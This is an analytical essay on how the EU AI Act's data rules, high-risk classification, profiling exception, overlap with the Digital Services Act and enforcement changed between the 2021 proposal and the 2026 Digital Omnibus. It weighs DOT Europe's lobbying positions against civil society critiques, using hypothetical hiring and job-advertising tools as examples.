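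In its October letter, DOT Europe also regretted that the negotiators were dividing responsibilities "within a vacuum", without connecting them to "limited liability". It did not explain the term, which in EU internet law usually means that a company hosting other people's content is not liable for it until it learns that the content is illegal. DOT Europe may have wanted similar protection for suppliers whose customers misuse AI. The concern is understandable, because a court might treat a supplier's legal duty to assist as a sign that the supplier shares the blame for harm. But the AI Act mostly sets duties and fines, while product liability rules and national law largely determine who compensates victims, so the negotiators could not have settled that question without also revising those laws.

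### Error-free data

The proposal's data rules would also have been a problem for the shipyard. Article 10 required training, validation and testing data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". DOT Europe called the provisions on training datasets "impractical" without specifying which, but other associations objected to this phrase specifically. The *Joint Letter on the European Commission's Proposal for an AI Act* called it an "impossible standard" and suggested "best efforts" instead. DIGITALEUROPE added that there was no common understanding of the terms, and that developers sometimes need to train a system on faulty data so that it can handle such data in use.

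Both of DIGITALEUROPE's points apply to the welds. Two inspectors will grade some photos differently, and it may be impossible to tell which grade is wrong. The shipyard may also want to include blurred photos because applicants will send them. Read literally, the proposal could have made either the inconsistent grades or the blurred photos a breach. A court might have been more lenient, since Article 8 required providers to consider a system's intended purpose when meeting the requirements.

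The Council eased the data rules in its general approach. The final text, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires data to be "sufficiently representative" and "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". This is close to the "best efforts" standard in the joint letter. It also addresses DOT Europe's complaint if the association had the same phrase in mind.

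The softer wording probably weakens applicants' protection only a little, because more specific duties remain. The shipyard still has to know where its data came from, look for gaps, and check for biases that could lead to discrimination. If nearly all the old photos came from one local training school, the tool might mark down good welds in a style taught abroad, even with every photo graded correctly. A check for bias could reveal this problem, but correcting errors would not.

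Such checks sometimes require sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnic origin, which EU data protection law normally restricts. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process this data for the checks under strict conditions. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) extended the permission to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models, where strictly necessary.

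General-purpose models raised a different data problem because their makers collect so much material from the web. In October 2023, DOT Europe argued that this collection is continuous and the amount of content too great for companies to disclose it all. The final Act requires only a "sufficiently detailed summary". According to PYMNTS (2025), the Commission released the mandatory template for this summary in July 2025. Models released after 2 August 2025 need a summary from the start, and makers of older models have until 2 August 2027.

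## Which uses should be high-risk, and where the Digital Services Act already applies

A social network with 60 million users in the EU might run two AI systems. One ranks the posts in each person's feed by how likely that person is to read or share them. The other decides which users see each paid job advertisement. Both predict people's behaviour from their personal data, but only the second is used for a purpose listed in Annex III.

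### Two routes into the category

Article 6 of the Commission's proposal, which a Council of the EU working paper reproduces, set out two ways for an AI system to count as high-risk. The first, based on product safety, covered AI that is itself a regulated product or a safety component of one, if an outside body has to check that product before sale. Software that helps steer a surgical robot is an example.

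The second route was Annex III, which listed specific uses in eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare, law enforcement, migration, and the courts. The employment uses included AI for recruiting people, "notably for advertising vacancies", screening applications and evaluating candidates. This made the job advertising tool high-risk, but not the feed. The proposal had no further test, so a listed use was high-risk however small a part the software played in the decision.

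Article 7 let the Commission add uses to the annex without a new law. A new use had to fall within one of the eight areas and be at least as risky as those already listed. To judge the risk, the Commission had to consider how many people the use affected, whether they could avoid or reverse the outcome, and how well existing EU law already protected them. It could not add a ninth area or remove a use from the list.

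### A shorter list or a longer one

In a September 2021 press release, DOT Europe asked for the high-risk category to be limited to "dangerous and harmful applications" and warned against "hasty categorization". It did not name a use that should come off the list. It is also unclear whether "harmful" meant already known to cause harm or capable of causing it. A hiring tool is not harmful in itself, and the Commission had chosen its uses because of the harm they could do if they went wrong. A law covering only applications already known to be harmful would have applied only after people had been harmed. DOT Europe probably meant that the possible harm should be serious, which was a reasonable request, since the proposal took this for granted for every use on the list.

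In its website summary, DOT Europe also asked for "modalities for amending the definition of high-risk AI". Article 7 already provided a procedure for adding uses, so DOT Europe presumably wanted tighter conditions or a way to remove uses too.

By November 2022, DOT Europe was concerned that the list of high-risk uses would grow. In the statement launching its video campaign, El Ramly warned that "designating all AI systems as high-risk or including more areas" would raise development costs and discourage innovation. None of the three institutions had proposed making all AI high-risk. The warning about more areas was fairer, because legislators did want to add uses. The Council's general approach, adopted a month later, added the pricing of life and health insurance.

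Civil society groups thought the list was too rigid. On 30 November 2021, 114 civil society organisations, including the network European Digital Rights (EDRi), issued a statement calling the risk-based approach "dysfunctional" in its current form. They argued that a system's risk depends partly on where and how someone uses it, which legislators cannot fully know in advance. They also objected that the Commission could add uses only within the eight existing areas. If a serious new risk appeared elsewhere, the EU would need to amend the law, which takes years. In *Draft AI Act*, its response to the Commission's consultation, the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch also asked legislators to rethink the risk-based approach.

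DOT Europe worried that a list of high-risk uses would cover some harmless software, while the civil society groups worried that it would miss some dangerous software. Assessing every system individually would reduce both errors, but companies would not know their duties until the assessment was done. A list with an exemption for minor cases is a sensible compromise if the exemption is hard to abuse.

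### How the exemption developed

The Council added such an exemption in its general approach. A system with a listed use would not be high-risk if its output was "purely accessory" to the decision and therefore unlikely to cause a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Council also let the Commission remove uses from the list.

In June 2023, the Parliament proposed treating a listed use as high-risk only if it posed a "significant risk" of harm. That depended on how severe, likely and lasting the effects were and how many people they could reach. A company that thought its system fell below this threshold would have to notify the national authority, which would have three months to object.

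The final Act starts from the list again but has a broader exemption than the Council's. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text. Under Article 6(3), a listed system escapes the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as putting CVs into a uniform format.
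- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

The provider decides whether its system qualifies for the exemption. It must record its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, but it does not need an authority's approval first. This is convenient for companies and gives them a reason to interpret the conditions generously, particularly the one about preparatory work. Registration is therefore an important check, because it helps authorities find exemptions they may want to question.

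The Commission's original proposal for the Digital Omnibus on AI would have dropped registration for exempted systems. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, objected in *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The legislators kept the registration requirement but reduced the information that providers must supply, according to the preamble to the European Union's 2026 regulation. National authorities can still ask for the provider's written reasoning.

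DOT Europe also got part of what it wanted on amending the list. Under the final Article 7, the Commission can add, change or remove uses, but it may remove one only if it no longer poses a significant risk and removing it does not lower the overall level of protection. Only a new EU law can change the areas, so the civil society groups did not get the flexibility they had asked for.

### Profiling and the job advertisement

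The only exception to the exemption is that a system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people. The Act uses the definition of profiling in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), where it means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their interests, behaviour or performance at work.

DOT Europe opposed this exception in the first point of its October 2023 letter, while negotiators were still working on the wording. It argued that an automatic rule would create an "overly broad and disproportionate new high-risk area", and that profiling should count as high-risk only where it has "significant legal effects on the individual".

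The final wording is narrower than DOT Europe feared. It applies only to systems that already have a listed use, so the social network's feed is not high-risk even though it profiles every user. But the association's concern was valid for minor tools. Software that uses an applicant's past replies to predict when they would like to be interviewed arguably profiles them, although this narrow task does not affect anyone's chances.

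DOT Europe's alternative would have exempted much more than that. DOT Europe also said that a general link between profiling and harm to fundamental rights would be inconsistent with the GDPR. Yet the GDPR's rule on automated decisions covers decisions that have legal effects or affect a person "similarly significantly", and its preamble gives online recruitment as an example. Rejecting a job applicant usually doesn't change their legal rights, so a test based only on legal effects could miss most hiring decisions.

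If the job advertising tool simply maximises clicks, it can prevent women from seeing a vacancy. For example, an employer pays for 200 displays of a vacancy on a platform with 1,000 qualified users in the area, half of them women. Based on past clicks, the tool predicts that 3 per cent of the men and 2 per cent of the women would click. An even split would bring an expected five clicks (100 × 0.03 + 100 × 0.02). Showing all 200 advertisements to men would bring six, so the tool would show none to women.

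Nobody intended this result, and the women cannot complain about an advertisement they never knew existed. Under DOT Europe's wording, the platform could have argued that choosing an audience is only preparatory work with no legal effect. The final Act rules out that argument because the tool profiles people, so the tool has to meet the high-risk requirements, which include checks for this kind of bias.

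| Text | Ordinary feed | Job advertising tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Not high-risk | High-risk |
| Council general approach, December 2022 | Not high-risk | High-risk unless "purely accessory" |
| Parliament's text, June 2023 | High-risk if the risk is significant | High-risk if the risk is significant |
| DOT Europe's letter, October 2023 | Not high-risk | Possibly exempt |
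| Final Act, 2024 | Not high-risk | High-risk |

The entries for the job tool assume that the platform offers it for recruitment. The final text refers to AI intended "to place targeted job advertisements". A platform that uses one system to advertise both shoes and jobs might argue that it never intended the system for recruitment, and it is unclear whether an authority would accept that.

### Recommender systems and the Digital Services Act

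Only the Parliament's text classed social media feeds as high-risk. In June 2023, the Parliament added to Annex III the recommender systems that very large social media platforms use to select or rank the user posts and videos each person sees. It reasoned that these platforms reach so many people that their choices can influence public debate and elections. Among DOT Europe's members in 2021, the addition mattered most to Facebook, TikTok, Snap, Twitter and Google, which owns YouTube. It did not cover Amazon's product recommendations or Spotify's recommendations of licensed music.

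DOT Europe replied in its October letter that the AI Act should avoid overlapping with the Digital Services Act (DSA), which it said "adequately regulates" the recommender systems of very large platforms. The letter is its earliest known text to make this argument. DOT Europe could hardly have called the DSA adequate in September 2021, because the EU did not adopt it until 2022. Another technology association, CCIA Europe (2023), had already asked the negotiators in July to avoid "regulatory overlap".

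The DSA covers platforms' liability, content moderation, advertising and wider effects on society (Calvet-Bademunt and Barata, 2024, *The Digital Services Act Meets the AI Act*). All but the smallest platforms must explain in their terms and conditions the main criteria they use to recommend content. Very large platforms must also offer a version of each recommender system that does not use profiling, such as a feed in date order. Every year they must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including risks to elections, fundamental rights and children, and consider how their recommender systems contribute to them. They must then reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit.

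*AI Act and DSA* points out that the AI Act also uses the term "systemic risk", but only for general-purpose AI models. A feed can therefore pose a systemic risk under the Digital Services Act without being covered by the AI Act's use of the term.

DOT Europe's argument is fairly strong for feeds. The high-risk requirements suit a tool with a defined task, such as grading exams. It is hard to say what an accurate feed would be, or how a person could meaningfully oversee the ranking of billions of posts. The DSA instead requires the platform to examine the effects of its whole service, including its design and moderation, and most concerns about feeds are about these effects.

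Calling the DSA's rules adequate was premature, however. When DOT Europe wrote its letter, the rules had applied to the first very large platforms for about two months, and the platforms had not yet published any risk assessments or audits. The DSA also leaves much of the initial judgement about risk to the platforms. The high-risk requirements would at least have set some minimum standards for testing and documentation before a system was used.

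The argument is weaker for the job advertising tool, because there the AI Act adds requirements more specific than the DSA's. The DSA bans advertising based on profiling with sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, but sex is not in that category, so the ban would not stop the tool from showing the vacancy only to men. The platform would have to consider discrimination in its annual assessment, but alongside all the other risks of a service with 60 million users.

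The negotiators removed recommender systems from the list, as DOT Europe wanted. In the same passage of its letter, DOT Europe argued that upcoming rules on political advertising already dealt with systems used to influence votes, but the final Annex III still includes AI intended to influence an election or people's voting behaviour. It excludes tools that only help to organise a campaign.

Article 2(5) of the final Act leaves intact the DSA's rules on when online intermediaries are liable for other people's content. Several recitals, which AI-Regulation Chair's *Tools for Navigating the EU AI Act* reproduces, also refer to the DSA. The DSA already requires very large platforms and search engines to manage their risks. Under Recital 118, companies that build AI into these services should therefore be presumed to meet the "corresponding obligations" of the AI Act, unless significant risks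 emerge that the DSA does not cover. Under Recital 119, an AI system, such as a chatbot that searches the web, can itself be an online service covered by the DSA. Recital 120 connects the labelling of AI-generated content with platforms' duty to deal with disinformation.

The presumption in recital 118 would have been valuable to DOT Europe's members as an article, but a recital can only help to interpret the Act. The presumption also ends with a reference to risks in "models", so it may not cover a system such as the job advertising tool. A platform would be unwise to rely on its DSA assessment instead of the documentation and testing that the AI Act requires for that tool.

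### Who enforces the rules

DOT Europe complained in 2021 of "complex enforcement mechanisms" but did not describe simpler ones. Under the proposal, each member state would choose its own authorities to supervise AI, and a European board would help them coordinate. A social network available in all 27 countries could have faced several authorities that disagreed about the same system. The case for national supervision is that local authorities know the language and the labour market, and can work with the bodies that already handle discrimination complaints.

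The final Act kept national authorities in charge of most AI systems, but gave the Commission's AI Office responsibility for general-purpose models and for systems that a company builds on its own model. The Digital Omnibus amended Article 75 so that the AI Office alone supervises AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* dates the change to 2 August 2026.

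The Commission already enforces the DSA's special rules for these platforms, so one institution now applies both laws. The AI Act's preamble makes the DSA's risk assessments, mitigation measures and audits the "first point of entry" for assessing such AI. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. DOT Europe had argued for something close to this in 2023.

Having a single supervisor will not necessarily make enforcement more lenient. The AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to systems and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover on companies that don't comply. National authorities can ask it to look into a suspected breach, and it must tell them within four months whether it will act. But officials may use information gathered under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. This protects companies that cooperate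 with an investigation, but it gives up much of the benefit of having one institution in charge of both laws.

Supervision of the job advertising tool is still split between the AI Office, which supervises the platform as the tool's provider, and national authorities, which supervise the employers that use it. The change benefited DOT Europe's members more than it benefited their customers.

### The delay and the draft guidelines

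The European Parliament approved the Omnibus in mid-June 2026, and the Council gave final approval on 29 June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

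The official reason was that companies lacked the technical standards they needed to comply. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament briefing *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026). By late October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management.

The Omnibus also narrowed the product safety route. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient is no longer a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. Software that shortens the wait for a lift would normally not be a safety component, but software that stops the doors from closing on someone would be. None of the changes explained in the preamble affects the Annex III list or the profiling exception. Raposo, who considers the high-risk rules excessive, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and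 a Frozen Problem* (2026). That is largely right about which uses count as high-risk, but not about the supervision of very large platforms.

Companies also need guidance on borderline cases. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026, but it did not release a draft until 19 May. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover general principles, regulated products and Annex III separately, and give examples of systems that should and should not be high-risk. CADE reports that CDT Europe, a digital rights group, warned that several of the examples could lead authorities to apply the law inconsistently.

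The consultation closed on 23 July after an extension, and the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy. The Commission does not appear to have adopted them by early December. The guidelines will not be binding, but national authorities and the AI Office will probably start from them.

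The delay may benefit existing products for longer than the new date suggests, because a high-risk system already on the market before 2 December 2027 does not have to meet the new requirements until its design changes significantly. The social network could launch its job advertising tool before that date to qualify for this exemption. Platforms retrain such tools often, and the preamble is unclear on whether retraining on new data counts as a significant design change.
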